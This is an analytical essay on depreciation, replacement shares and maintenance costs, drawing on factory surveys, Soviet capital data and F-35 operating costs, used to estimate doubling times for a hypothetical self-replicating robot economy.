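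Running machines for more hours speeds growth even if all wear comes from use. Take a machine that builds 0.7 copies of itself a year and loses 20 per cent a year, for a net rate of 0.5. Doubling its hours doubles both figures, to 1.4 and 40 per cent, for a net rate of 1.0. The machine builds the same number of copies over its life in half the time, so the stock grows twice as fast. Doubling the output but leaving the loss at 20 per cent would wrongly give a net rate of 1.2, and the stock would appear to double in about seven months instead of just over eight.

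### Which rate to use

These are reasonable starting points for converting a gross rate into a net one. The second column applies to plants that work two shifts, and the third to plants that run continuously.

| Asset | Two shifts | Round the clock | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools and other machinery | 13% | 21% | US car-industry rates; half the wear from use |
| Industrial robots | 10% | 22% | Economists' usual rate; all the wear from use |
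| Humanoid robots | 33% | 33% | A three-year life, assumed for near-continuous work |
| Factory buildings | 3% | 3% | Excludes refurbishment of about 3.5% |
| Computers | 30% | 30% | Old data, mostly obsolescence |

The figures for humanoids are judgements and could easily be 20 or 50 per cent. For machinery, a cautious analyst could follow Canada and use 19 per cent at today's hours, as long as the capital stock is calculated from the same assumptions. The split between age and use in the third column is also a guess, because the resale studies record a machine's age but not its running hours.

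For a stock that is half buildings and half machinery, these rates average 8 per cent on two shifts and 12 per cent round the clock. The difference of four percentage points falls between Binder's two estimates of how much growth is lost when wear rises in proportion to output.

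## Adjusting for the youth of a fast-growing stock

Official depreciation rates come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, where old and new machines work side by side. If a stock doubles every year and its machines last at least five years, half of them are less than a year old, three-quarters are less than two and 97 per cent are less than five. Few have had time to wear out, so the factories should need to use much less of their output for replacements.

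### The replacement share

The replacement share is the part of all newly built capital that only makes good what has been retired. Under geometric depreciation, a stock *K* loses *dK* a year. To grow at rate *g*, it has to make up that loss and add another *gK*, so it builds (g + d)K in total and the replacement share is:

d / (g + d)

Under fixed-life retirement, the machines that retire today are those the factories built *L* years ago. If building has grown at rate *g* ever since, the factories were then building e^(−gL) times as much as they build now, so the replacement share is:

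e^(−gL)

Popov's *Life cycle of the centrally planned economy* (2006) takes this rule from the growth theorist Evsey Domar, who used it to show that fast growth reinforces itself by leaving more investment for expansion. The table compares the two formulas for a depreciation rate of 10 per cent and a service life of 12 years.

| | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement share, geometric | 77% | 13% |
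| Replacement share, fixed life | 70% | 0.024% |
| Average age, geometric | 7.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Average age, fixed life | 5.6 years | 1.4 years |

If the stock grows at rate g, its average age is 1/(g + d) with geometric depreciation at rate d, and 1/g − L/(e^(gL) − 1) with a fixed life of L. At 3 per cent growth, the two assumptions give similar replacement shares. When the stock doubles every year, replacement still uses an eighth of everything built under geometric depreciation. With fixed lives, only one machine in every 4,096 built is a replacement, because output has doubled twelve times since the retiring machines were new.

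In the United States, replacement took a larger share of investment as growth slowed. Kuznets and Jenks (1961), in *Trends in Total Capital Formation, 1869-1955*, estimate that retirements took 25 per cent of gross investment between 1889 and 1908 and 64 per cent between 1929 and 1955. Over the same period, growth in investment slowed from 58 per cent a decade to 18 per cent. At those growth rates, replacement would take 25 and 61 per cent of investment if all buildings and equipment lasted exactly 30 years. Kuznets and Jenks had no scrapping records, so they assumed a life for each type of asset and removed it from the stock when that life ended. Their figures therefore show how slower growth affects replacement if assets have fixed lives, but not how long assets really last.

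### When official rates overstate the drag

Official depreciation rates measure the fall in a machine's value, which begins before its output falls. In Kuznets and Jenks's estimates, retirements were only 50 to 60 per cent of depreciation until the 1920s, so an economy that invested just enough to cover depreciation would have added to its capacity.

Economists have long argued about whether replacement is a constant share of the capital stock. In the 1960s Dale Jorgenson defended the assumption with a theorem that replacement approaches a constant share for almost any pattern of wear. Martin Feldstein and Michael Rothschild replied that the share is constant only if every machine decays at the same exponential rate or the whole stock grows at a constant rate. Bitros (2008) reviews the dispute in *The Proportionality Hypothesis in Capital Theory* and argues that economists should abandon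 the assumption, largely because firms choose when to replace machines.

The retirement rate depends on how fast the stock grows. If machines last exactly twelve years, 6.9 per cent of the stock retires each year at 3 per cent growth, but only 0.017 per cent when the stock doubles every year. A retirement rate from a slow-growing economy therefore doesn't apply to a fast-growing robot economy.

If robots last exactly twelve years and each builds 0.7 robots a year, subtracting 10 percentage points from the annual growth rate overstates the doubling time by about two months.

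The overstatement can disappear, or even reverse, if the gross rate comes from official capital stocks instead of the price and output of a new machine. The plant that keeps twelve robots at work by buying one a year builds 8.4 robots a year, or 0.7 per robot. An analyst who writes off 10 per cent of the stock each year would value it at ten robots and calculate a gross rate of 0.84. Subtracting 0.10 leaves 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 at which these robots could multiply.

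The error is larger for machine tools, which last 25 years and lose 7.8 per cent of their value a year. If each tool can build a quarter of a tool a year, the stock takes 2.8 years to double, but the official method gives 1.7 years. The true figure is probably in between, since old tools lose some capacity. Both Forethought's factory calculation and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* use official stocks, so the youth of the future stock is not a reason to shorten their doubling times.

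The benefit of youth also depends on how long machines last compared with the doubling time. The next table gives the replacement share for different machine lives. In the last column, the stock loses a constant share of 1/*L* each year.

| Service life | 3% growth, fixed life | Doubling every year, fixed life | Doubling every year, constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99% | 84% | 85% |
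| 1 year | 97% | 50% | 59% |
| 3 years | 91% | 13% | 32% |
| 12 years | 70% | 0.02% | 11% |
| 30 years | 41% | almost none | 5% |

Fast growth does little to reduce the replacement share of production for items that last a few months, such as cutting tools and some spare parts, because factories have to replace most of them whatever the growth rate. Humanoid robots with three-year lives are in the middle, and replacement would take between an eighth and a third of their production. The reduction is largest for presses and buildings. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, a later instalment of Binder's calculation, points out that an economy doubling every year would grow more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the stock by the time it wore out.

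### Young machines also fail

Both formulas leave out machines that fail soon after installation. The best-known evidence on such failures is F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap's 1978 study of airliner components at United Airlines, which found six patterns in how the chance of failure changes with age. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* gives the approximate share of components in each pattern.

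| How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of component types |
|---|---|
| High when new, then roughly constant | 68% |
| Constant throughout | 14% |
| Low when new, then rises quickly to a constant level | 7% |
| Rises gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| High when new, then constant, then rises sharply | 4% |
| Roughly constant, then rises sharply | 2% |

Accendo describes these as shares of failures, but Nowlan and Heap counted types of component. Only 6 per cent of the types had a clear wear-out age, and 72 per cent were unusually likely to fail when new.

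Later researchers repeated the exercise on other equipment, including a US Navy unit in a 1998 study. The maintenance consultants Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette compare the studies in an article for Reliabilityweb and report that, depending on the study, between 83 and 97 per cent of equipment had a constant chance of failure for at least part of its life. They add that the curves describe properly designed, installed and maintained components. A bearing that was misaligned during installation can look as if it is wearing out.

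These findings weaken the case for fixed lives, since a part that fails at random is as likely to fail in a young machine as in an old one. But machines are seldom scrapped because a part fails. In Nowlan and Heap's data for one airliner engine, 31 per cent of engines failed within 1,000 hours of leaving the workshop, and mechanics could repair them and return them to service. WBDG, a US guide to building design, mentions independent studies which found that equipment often greatly outlasted its stated design life. It is therefore reasonable to lower the depreciation rate for a young stock of long-lived machines, but not to cut maintenance costs in the same proportion.

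A fast-growing stock loses more to early failures, because more of its machines are new. Moore and Plucknette suggest that the risky early period might last 30 days for a bearing and a year for a transformer. If the stock doubles every year, 5.5 per cent of its machines are in their first 30 days and half are in their first year. If it grows 3 per cent a year and its machines last twelve years, the shares are about 0.8 and 10 per cent.

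Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of new robots fail beyond repair within weeks. If the stock would otherwise grow at 0.7 a year, these failures reduce growth by 3.5 percentage points and lengthen the doubling time by almost three weeks. At 3 per cent growth, they reduce it by only half a point, because the factories build far fewer robots relative to the stock. Official rates from slow-growing economies would therefore understate this loss.

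### The old stock at the start

A robot economy would begin with today's machines, many of them old. If these last twelve years and come from an economy that grew by 3 per cent a year, 6.9 per cent of the stock would retire in the first year. Rapid building would soon make the old machines a small share of the stock. If the stock could double every year from the start, then after three years their retirements would reduce growth by less than one percentage point, and the total delay would be about two months.

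The early years would probably be slower than that. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Today's power stations would still supply up to half of the electricity after four years, so their repair and replacement would matter for much longer. Binder also expects investors in the first boom to divert resources from replacing worn-out equipment to building robots, chips and automated factories. That would speed up early growth but leave factories with older machines to replace later.

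### The bill when growth slows

A young stock postpones most of its replacement, and if growth continues, the economy will be much larger by the time that work is due. If growth stops, the same work falls on an economy that has not grown. Suppose robots with twelve-year lives have doubled in number every year for a long time, and then a shortage of ore or land halts expansion. Over the next eight years, only 6 per cent of the robots would retire. The other 94 per cent would retire in the four years after that, including half of the stock in the twelfth year.

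If each robot can build 0.7 robots a year, replacing half the stock in one year would take about 70 per cent of that year's output, which people might by then rely on for consumption. Managers who saw this surge coming could spread it out by replacing some robots early and overhauling others. If robots instead failed at random at 10 per cent a year, replacement would take a steady 14 per cent of output from the start. Geometric depreciation assumes this constant failure rate, so if robots' lives turned out to be fixed, it would overstate wear during the boom and miss the later surge.

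Soviet industry also grew quickly and then aged. The economist Popov reports that the average age of its equipment rose from 8.3 years in 1970 to 10.3 in 1989, while the share more than 20 years old rose from 8 to 14 per cent. In the 1980s, Soviet factories retired only 2 to 3 per cent of their capital a year, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in American manufacturing. Replacement generally made up less than 20 per cent of gross investment, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in the United States.

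Popov blames planners who had to meet output quotas. Replacing a machine stopped production for a while, whereas building a new plant added to existing capacity. Factories therefore kept repairing old equipment, and spending on major repairs came to more than a third of annual investment.

But a growing economy would have a low replacement share even with good planning. If machines last 26 years, about the Soviet average, the fixed-life formula gives a share of 12 per cent at 8 per cent growth. A slowdown also raises the average age, even without neglect, from 8.8 years at 8 per cent growth to 10.3 at 5 per cent. Soviet capital growth did slow over these decades, which could explain much of the ageing.

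It is also unclear how much the ageing of capital slowed growth. Growth in output per worker fell from about 6 per cent a year in the 1950s to 1 per cent in the 1980s, and Popov considers the failure to replace old capital the most important cause. His simulation can't establish that, because it assumes that investment raises output more when a larger share of it goes to replacement. Other economists emphasise how hard it was to substitute machines for workers. By the late 1980s, about a quarter of industrial capacity had no workers to run it. An economy able to build its own workers would avoid this shortage.

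*Is Soviet Capital Too Old?* (1987) calculates that shorter service lives for machines would have raised Soviet industrial output by only a few percentage points. Over two or three decades, that would have added a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth, so the age of the machines probably accounted for only a small part of the slowdown in Soviet growth.

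## Estimating the factory maintenance bill and what monitoring can save

Canadian manufacturers, like Soviet factories, spent heavily on repair, putting 36 per cent of their equipment budgets between 1956 and 2005 into maintaining existing machines. This spending is *m* in the growth equation. Most of it never appears in investment statistics because firms count the work of contractors and their own mechanics as a running cost.

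Engineers usually quote maintenance as a percentage of replacement asset value, the cost today of buying all of a plant's equipment new. A plant with $100 million of equipment by that measure and a $3 million repair budget is at 3 per cent. Consultancies gather many of these figures from their clients, often without publishing the sample. *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, by Thomas and Weiss, cites a range of 1.8 to 5 per cent from a 2006 engineering article by Eti, Ogaji and Probert.

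Other measures are much less useful. In the same list of published estimates, maintenance ranges from 0.5 to 25 per cent of sales, and a summary page from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions estimates of 15 to 70 per cent of the cost of goods produced. Even 15 per cent is hard to believe as an average, because the entire payroll came to about 15 per cent of sales in the industries that Thomas and Weiss studied.

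### What the surveys measured

The longest record comes from Canada, where the government has asked organisations each year what they spend on new assets and on repairs. *Maintenance and Repair* (Schmitz and McGrattan, 1999) brought this little-used survey to economists' attention. Repair spending equalled about 6 per cent of Canadian GDP, more than four times what the country spent on research and development. Organisations spent about half as much on repairing equipment as on new equipment, and about a fifth as much on repairing buildings as on new buildings.

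Those ratios can badly distort a growth estimate, because new investment rises with growth and the repair bill mostly doesn't. If a stock of machines doubles every year and loses 9 per cent to depreciation, its owners have to build new machines equal to 78 per cent of the stock each year. An analyst who assumed that repair costs half as much as new equipment would then subtract 39 points from growth. The estimate should instead carry over the ratio of repair to the stock of machines.

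Albonico, Kalyvitis and Pappa (2013), in *Capital Maintenance and Depreciation over the Business Cycle*, calculate that ratio from the same survey. Canadian manufacturers spent 4.9 per cent of the value of their equipment on maintenance each year, or 6 per cent of output. For the United States, they could find comparable data only for 2007 to 2009, when the Census Bureau asked factories what they paid for repair services. Their American figure, 3.1 per cent of the value of equipment, is probably too low because it leaves out the cost of the factories' own mechanics.

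NIST surveyed maintenance managers to try to fill the gap in American data. Thomas and Weiss (2020), in *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, sent the questions by post and email and publicised them through newsletters and talks. They received 85 responses and kept 71. They don't give a response rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. They estimate that American factories spent $57.3 billion on machinery maintenance in 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval $42.4 billion to $72.2 billion), which is 1.8 per cent of sales or 3.8 per cent of value added.

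Including one plant's response raises the total from $57.3 billion to $72.2 billion, because the plant reported a ratio of maintenance to sales nearly ten times higher than the typical figures. The response may have been a mistake, but the plant was in an industry that makes precision parts, where high maintenance is at least plausible. In their follow-up paper, Thomas and Weiss recalculated the total 10,000 times, each time drawing three-quarters of the responses at random and varying the method of scaling them up, and got an average of $81.6 billion. A separate estimate, based on repair workers' pay and purchases of repair services instead of the survey, is $47.5 billion.

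The estimate's coverage is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It excludes refining, chemicals, food and textiles because nobody from those industries replied. It includes primary metals, but none of the 71 responses came from that industry, so the figure for steelworks is extrapolated from other kinds of factory. A self-replicating economy would need a great deal of steel, fuel and chemicals, all made in plants with furnaces, pumps and extensive piping. For those plants, a cautious analyst would use the upper half of the 1.8 to 5 per cent range.

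Among the survey's respondents, excluding the outlier, maintenance was 2.1 per cent of sales for makers of machinery and electronics, and also for a group that includes wood, paper, plastics and fabricated metal. It was 0.9 per cent for a group that includes vehicles and electrical equipment. Carmakers buy most of a car's value as finished parts, which raises their sales without adding equipment that needs repair, so the lower figure doesn't mean that car plants are easy to maintain.

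| Evidence | What it counts | Share of output | Share of equipment stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian manufacturing, 1956–2005 | Equipment; staff and contractors | 6% | 4.9% |
| US Census, 2007–09 | Equipment and buildings; contractors only | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| NIST survey, 2016 | Machinery; staff and contractors | 3.8% | – |

The last two rows give a rough idea of how much repair factories buy from outside. If contractors cost 1.8 per cent of output and all maintenance costs 3.8 per cent, about half the bill goes to contractors, and value added already excludes that half. The split is uncertain because the Census figure includes buildings and leaves out spare parts. Albonico and colleagues also believe that employees do most maintenance.

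### From a percentage to points of growth

Suppose a plant would cost $100 million to replace, but its machines are partly worn and worth $60 million. After paying its contractors, it has $30 million of value added a year, so its gross replication rate is 0.5 a year. Subtracting 8 per cent for depreciation leaves 0.42, which gives a doubling time of 1.65 years before the cost of the plant's own repair crew. If annual maintenance costs 3 per cent of replacement asset value and half of that goes to contractors, the crew costs $1.5 million. That is 2.5 per cent of $60 million, so the growth rate falls by 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting the quoted 3 per cent would give nearly the same answer, but only because two mistakes almost cancel. It counts the contractors twice and uses the equipment's replacement value instead of its current value.

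The next table repeats the calculation across the published range, and for a second plant that is identical except for its value added of only $10 million.

| Maintenance, share of replacement asset value | Points of growth lost | Doubling time, $30m value added | Doubling time, $10m value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.5 | 1.71 years | 9.7 years |
| 3% | 2.5 | 1.75 years | 11.2 years |
| 5% | 4.2 | 1.83 years | 15.4 years |

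For the first plant, it hardly matters which end of the range is right. For the second, the choice adds almost six years.

The same method works for Forethought's factory calculation, in which each dollar of capital produces 48 cents of value added a year. At that rate, maintenance at NIST's 3.8 per cent of value added takes 1.8 percentage points off annual growth, or 2.6 points using the higher average from the 10,000 recalculations. On the Canadian figure, repairs cost 4.9 per cent of the value of machinery a year, which is 2.5 per cent of the whole capital stock if half of it is machinery. The estimates are reassuringly close given that they come from different surveys in two countries, but both leave out buildings.

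For buildings, the depreciation rate of 3 per cent needs a further 3.5 per cent for refurbishment, which owners generally treat as investment, so value added doesn't exclude it. A stock that is half machinery and half buildings therefore needs about 3 points a year:

- machinery: half of 4.9 per cent, since contractors' bills are already out, on half the stock, or 1.2 points
- buildings: 3.5 per cent on half the stock, or 1.8 points

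Subtracting three percentage points from Forethought's growth rate after depreciation lowers it from 0.40 to 0.37 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.73 years to 1.87, or by about seven weeks. Three points is half the illustrative six for maintenance in the growth equation, but those six also covered cutting tools and other consumables.

Factories that run day and night would spend more on repair but also produce more. In the Canadian data, maintenance rises in booms and falls in slumps. The correlation between maintenance and output, both measured as deviations from trend, is 0.63, and the ratio of maintenance to capital moves with output almost as closely. Machines that run more hours need more repair, which would explain the pattern, although firms may also put off repairs when money is short. If machinery repair rises in proportion to hours, it takes the same share of output as before.

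### When it pays to repair less

The repair rate is partly a choice, and cheaper machines should push it down. Albonico and colleagues write the depreciation rate as

δ = ξ[ψU^φ + (1 − ψ)e^(−γM/K)]^θ

Here *U* is how intensively firms use their machines, *M/K* is maintenance per unit of capital, and the Greek letters are constants. Working machines harder raises depreciation. Maintenance lowers it, but each extra dollar does less than the one before because the exponential term flattens out. A firm should keep spending on maintenance until the last dollar preserves as much capital as a dollar of new equipment would buy. If new machines halve in price, each repair dollar has to preserve twice as much equipment to be worth spending.

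The model's predictions followed the Canadian survey fairly closely, even though its estimation left out the maintenance data. The model implies that depreciation rises strongly in booms, contrary to the usual finding that it is about constant. But nobody observes depreciation directly over the business cycle, so this result depends on the model's equation being right.

Schmitz and McGrattan also found signs that firms repair old equipment instead of buying new, to a large extent in some periods. More recently Mejia, an economist at MIT, has argued that American firms buy more equipment and repair less when taxes on capital fall. In his model, the 2017 tax cut raises output per person by 0.6 per cent in the long run, half as much as in the same model without maintenance.

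If robots kept getting cheaper to build, an economy would probably repair them less and scrap them sooner. Its maintenance bill would shrink while its depreciation rate rose, so both figures in an estimate have to come from the same fleet.

### How a failure gives warning

Most factories use more than one approach to maintenance. Reactive maintenance means waiting until something breaks. Preventive maintenance follows a schedule, such as changing a gearbox's oil every 5,000 hours whatever its condition. Condition-based maintenance is done when a measurement, such as heat or vibration, shows that a part is deteriorating. Predictive maintenance uses such measurements to estimate when the part will fail, though many engineers, including Thomas and Weiss, group the two together. In their survey, 46 per cent of machinery maintenance was reactive, 32 per cent preventive and 17 per cent predictive.

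Waiting for equipment to break down is sometimes sensible. Thomas and Weiss give the example of a light bulb, because the other bulbs still light the room, its failure damages nothing else, a spare is cheap, and changing it takes no special tools or skill. They think very little factory equipment is like this. A steel furnace clearly isn't, but a large fleet of identical humanoid robots might be, if another robot could take over at once and the failed one didn't drop anything.

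Preventive maintenance, by contrast, wastes parts that still work. Most of the airliner components Nowlan and Heap studied had no clear wear-out age, so a fixed schedule is often a poor guide to when a part will fail. But such parts can still give warning shortly before they fail, and monitoring relies on this.

When a ball bearing has a small pit in its outer ring, each ball knocks as it rolls over the pit, at a rate that depends only on the bearing's shape and speed. A bearing with nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they run in, on a shaft that turns 30 times a second, knocks 108 times a second (half of nine, times 30, times 0.8). A sensor on the housing picks this up as a 108-hertz vibration that a healthy bearing doesn't have. As the pit spreads, the signal gets stronger, and software can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach the level at which similar bearings have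 failed.

Temperature usually gives a later warning, since a bearing has to be rubbing quite badly before it heats up. Current is often the cheapest signal in a robot because the drive that controls each joint already measures it. A joint that draws 15 per cent more current than last month to make the same test movement is probably meeting more friction. Cold grease can also raise the current, so the test has to be done at the same temperature each time. Electronic parts can fail with no useful warning from any of these signals.

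How often someone takes a reading matters as much as the sensor. If a failing bearing gives six weeks' warning, a monthly check will always catch it, but a check every thirteen weeks will miss more than half of such failures. Permanent sensors close that gap, but they produce far more readings that could be false alarms.

If ten of a fleet's 1,000 joints will fail in the next month, a system that detects 90 per cent of coming failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy joints will raise about 59 alarms, of which nine are real. Mechanics who replace every flagged joint will discard about 50 good ones that month, more than the 42 joints they would change by replacing every joint on a two-year schedule. Monitoring saves parts only if false alarms are rare or a second test is cheap.

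### What happened in plants that monitor

The follow-up paper by Thomas and Weiss groups together the half of the NIST respondents that rely more on reactive maintenance. It then splits the rest into plants that rely more on schedules and plants that rely more on prediction.

| | More reactive half | Mostly preventive | More predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive share of maintenance | 69% | 23% | 21% |
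| Maintenance cost, share of sales | 1.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Unplanned downtime, share of planned production time | 10.4% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Defect rate | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

On these numbers, preventive maintenance is the best value. The preventive plants had about half the downtime of the reactive ones and spent slightly less. The predictive plants had 18.5 per cent less downtime than the preventive ones, but that is only one percentage point of production time, and they spent three times as much on maintenance. Including the fall in defects, the gain is worth perhaps 1 to 1.5 per cent of sales, against an extra cost of 2.9 per cent. The paper concludes that predictive maintenance may bring significant benefits, and suggests that firms using it may sell to customers who are unusually sensitive to delays and defects. That could make the extra cost worthwhile for those firms.

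The cost figure is shaky, however. Depending on which responses the computer drew, the predictive group's maintenance cost ranged from 0.8 to 7.6 per cent of sales, which suggests that a few plants determine the average. The two smaller groups have fewer than twenty plants each, and the paper calls the comparisons anecdotal. In the 2020 report, which compared the most and least reactive quarters of the sample, only two differences were statistically significant, both only at the 10 per cent level. Plants in the most reactive quarter lost more time to maintenance problems and held more stock to guard against them.

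The comparison may also overstate what a plant would gain by changing its approach. It groups plants by how much of their spending is reactive, but bad machines increase both reactive spending and downtime, so some of the link between the two is built into the grouping. The groups also differ in size. In the 2020 grouping, plants that relied more on prediction had average sales of $722 million a year, compared with $70 million for those that relied more on schedules. A large plant probably has newer machines and specialist staff, which would reduce stoppages even without its sensors.

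The survey's respondents may also have been unrepresentative. Moriarty, in *How organizations are reducing losses due to preventable maintenance issues*, describes asking a society of maintenance professionals to help publicise the survey among its members. Managers who belong to such a society probably run better maintenance departments than those who don't, which would make the average American plant look less reactive than it is. Surveys in other countries found similar results, though. Swedish firms spent 37 per cent of maintenance time on unplanned work, and about 48 per cent of 46 Belgian respondents said they relied heavily on reactive maintenance.

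Manufacturers have reported much larger gains. Thomas mentions reductions of 35 to 45 per cent in downtime and 65 to 95 per cent in defects from better maintenance, but cautions that such results are incomplete. The follow-up paper traces the downtime figure to a 2010 guide from a US government energy programme. The defect figures come from writing on total productive maintenance, a management method that involves machine operators in routine care, so they aren't evidence about sensors or forecasting. Firms are also more likely to report a success than a failure.

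Two-thirds of NIST's respondents expected to benefit from predictive maintenance themselves, and the average expected cut in downtime was 17 per cent, less than half the cut reported in the success stories. A fair test would fit sensors to a random half of a fleet of identical machines and compare the two halves over several years. A robot fleet would be well suited to this test.

### The most that better forecasting could save

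Much of what NIST counts as a maintenance loss would not slow a self-replicating economy. Its 2020 report estimates preventable losses at $119 billion, but $100 billion of this is lost sales, which, according to the report, other factories often pick up. The remaining $19 billion or so is nearly all the cost of idle workers, machines and energy during breakdowns.

Unplanned stops took 7.8 per cent of planned production time in the survey, and respondents attributed about a third of that, or roughly 2.5 per cent of production time, to maintenance problems. These stops already lower the value added in official statistics, so preventing them would raise Forethought's gross rate. The table gives estimates of how much a perfect forecaster could add to a rate of 0.48 if it cost nothing to run.

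| What it would prevent | Size today | Points of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stops due to maintenance problems | 2.5% of production time | 1.2 |
| Further damage and other costs of breakdowns | $16.3 billion a year | 0.5 |
| Needless scheduled work, if a third of it is needless | $6 billion a year | 0.2 |

Together these would raise the net rate from 0.37 to about 0.39 and shorten the doubling time by five weeks. The limit applies to any forecasting system, however capable its AI, because it assumes every failure is foreseen. Real systems would miss some failures and raise false alarms, and their sensors would need maintenance too.

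The gain could be larger in factories that run continuously. Many plants now do scheduled maintenance at night or at weekends, when the machines would be idle anyway. In a plant that never closes, four hours of scheduled maintenance a week would reduce output by 2.4 per cent. A breakdown can also stop other machines. If ten machines in a line each stop 2.5 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments and with no stock of parts between them, the line runs only 78 per cent of the time. A buffer of parts between machines prevents much of this, and holding stock is fairly cheap. The NIST respondents held about 3.5 per cent of their finished goods in case of breakdowns, at a cost of less than $1 billion a year nationally.

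Forecasting does little to slow wear. If sensors detect a misaligned shaft early, a mechanic can realign it and the bearings will last longer, but more often a sensor only shows how much life a part has left. Suppose a bearing lasts between two and six years, four on average. A factory that replaces every bearing at two years uses twice as many as one that waits for a warning, so monitoring halves its purchases, but the bearings wear just as fast. Timothy Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. A perfect forecast would let the owner change the motor between jobs, but the robot would still need 52 motors a year.

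## Checking the estimate against aircraft and military equipment

The factory surveys mostly cover machines bolted to the floor, which can be built as heavy as needed. A humanoid robot has to carry its own weight on dozens of joints, so it may need much more maintenance than a lathe. Aircraft can help check the upper end of the estimate because they are light for the loads they bear and have many moving parts, and governments publish what they cost to run.

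Operating and support cost is everything the armed forces spend on an aircraft after buying it, including pay for pilots and mechanics, fuel, spare parts, upgrades, and repair at depots, the workshops that strip and rebuild aircraft. Much of this isn't upkeep. Fuel is an input like a factory's electricity, which the gross replication rate already allows for, and a self-directing robot has no pilot. Mechanics' pay is upkeep, but military budgets usually count it together with pilots' pay. Some upgrades are repairs, such as replacing a bracket that keeps cracking with a stronger one, while others, such as a new radar, have more to do with obsolescence.

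### What the F-35 costs to keep

The best-documented case is the F-35, a stealth fighter that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, puts the cost of operating and supporting the American fleet until 2088 at $1.6 trillion. The Pentagon has since lowered its estimate. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) gives the new lifetime total as $1.93 trillion. Subtracting the $536 billion for developing and buying the jets leaves about $1.39 trillion for running them.

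Dividing $1.39 trillion by six decades and then by $536 billion gives a nearly meaningless 4.3 per cent a year. It understates the annual cost per jet in service, because deliveries continue into the 2040s and no jet flies for all sixty years. But inflation pushes the figure up, because the total includes spending in the 2070s without adjusting for fifty years of rising prices. The total also changes whenever planners change the retirement date, which the latest estimate brings forward from 2088 to 2083 for the Air Force version. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2024) found that lifetime estimates had risen 44 per cent in five years, partly because the services had decided to keep the jets longer.

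Annual spending per aircraft avoids most of these problems:

1. The services spent $6.2 billion on operating and support in 2024. The fleet grew from about 450 jets in 2021 to more than 800 in 2025, so it was probably around 700 in 2024, which makes $8.9 million per jet.
2. The latest contracts, as Breaking Defense reports them, put the Air Force version at about $92 million, the jump jet at $121.4 million and the carrier version at $110.8 million. In the mix the services plan to own, the average is about $100 million.
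3. Operating and support therefore costs about 9 per cent of the purchase price a year.
4. Taking out fuel and crew needs a breakdown, and the nearest one comes from older and quite different aircraft. RAND's *Managing U.S. Air Force Aircraft Operating and Support Costs*, by the American research institute, studied the KC-135 tanker and the C-130H transport. Fuel accounted for 31 per cent of the growth in their costs, unit personnel for 30 per cent, sustainment for 27 per cent, and modifications and other costs for 12 per cent.

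If the same shares held for the level of F-35 costs, removing fuel and all personnel would leave 3.5 per cent of the purchase price a year, and removing only fuel would leave about 6 per cent. The true figure for repair is probably nearer 6 per cent, because mechanics' work counts as repair and a fighter squadron has many more mechanics than pilots.

The choice of purchase price matters as much as the split. The contract price is the better denominator because the $536 billion includes development, which would add little to the cost of each robot in an economy building millions of copies. Dividing the $536 billion by the roughly 2,500 jets the Pentagon plans to own gives over $200 million each, which would halve the percentages.

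The program office's forecast is slightly higher. GAO reports it as $7.4 million a year for each Air Force jet and up to $8.5 million for each Navy jet, in 2012 dollars, for the mid-2030s, when the fleet will be near full size. Prices have risen by a little over a third since 2012, so these figures come to about $10 million and $11.6 million today, or 10 to 11 per cent of the jets' price.

### A second fighter

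The F-15EX is a new version of a 1970s fighter and lacks the F-35's stealth coating. Defense Daily's *Annual F-15EX Operations and Support Costs Lower Than F-35’s, AFLCMC Says* gives its operating and support cost as $10.8 million a year, a thirty-year average in 2020 dollars, or about $13 million in 2024 dollars. Assuming the F-15EX costs about as much to buy as an Air Force F-35, that is 14 per cent of its purchase price a year. Using the RAND shares to remove fuel and personnel leaves 5.5 per cent, and removing only fuel leaves just under 10 per cent.

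The Air Force office that produced the $10.8 million figure says the F-15EX costs less to run than the F-35, but the figures here show the opposite. The two estimates probably assume different flying hours or count different costs. Until someone puts them on the same basis, the difference between 6 and 10 per cent is better treated as uncertainty in the method than as a real difference between the aircraft.

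The Congressional Budget Office's *Availability, Use, and Operating and Support Costs of F-35 Fighter Aircraft* (2025) compares aircraft on the same basis and finds that F-35As have recently cost less to operate and support than F-22s, more than F-16s and about as much as the older F-15Es. The F-35A, the newest and most complex of these fighters, is therefore roughly in line with its predecessors on cost, but its availability is much worse.

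### Jets that can't fly

Between 2021 and 2025, the share of time that American F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 per cent, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 per cent. The fleet grew by more than three-quarters, but the number of jets fit to fly at any moment rose only from about 300 to 350.

Some of this has little to do with wear. The services accepted new jets that could not yet fly missions because their software was late, which pulled down the 2025 figure. The program office also blames corrosion, slow depot repair and a shortage of parts. It attributes these problems to an early decision to put spending on new aircraft ahead of the workshops and stocks needed to support them. The same temptation would arise in a robot economy trying to double quickly. CBO's comparison with other aircraft shows that a seven-year-old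 F-35A has been available about as often as a 36-year-old F-16, which suggests that the fleet's newness doesn't fully explain the problem.

Downtime slows growth more than the cost of repairs does. The stock described earlier would double in a year without upkeep, and in 15 months with 8 points of depreciation and 6 of maintenance. If its machines work only 67 per cent of the time, the gross growth rate falls from 0.69 to 0.46 a year and the stock takes 2.1 years to double. At 44 per cent, it takes 4.2 years. Maintenance costs alone add less than two months to the doubling time.

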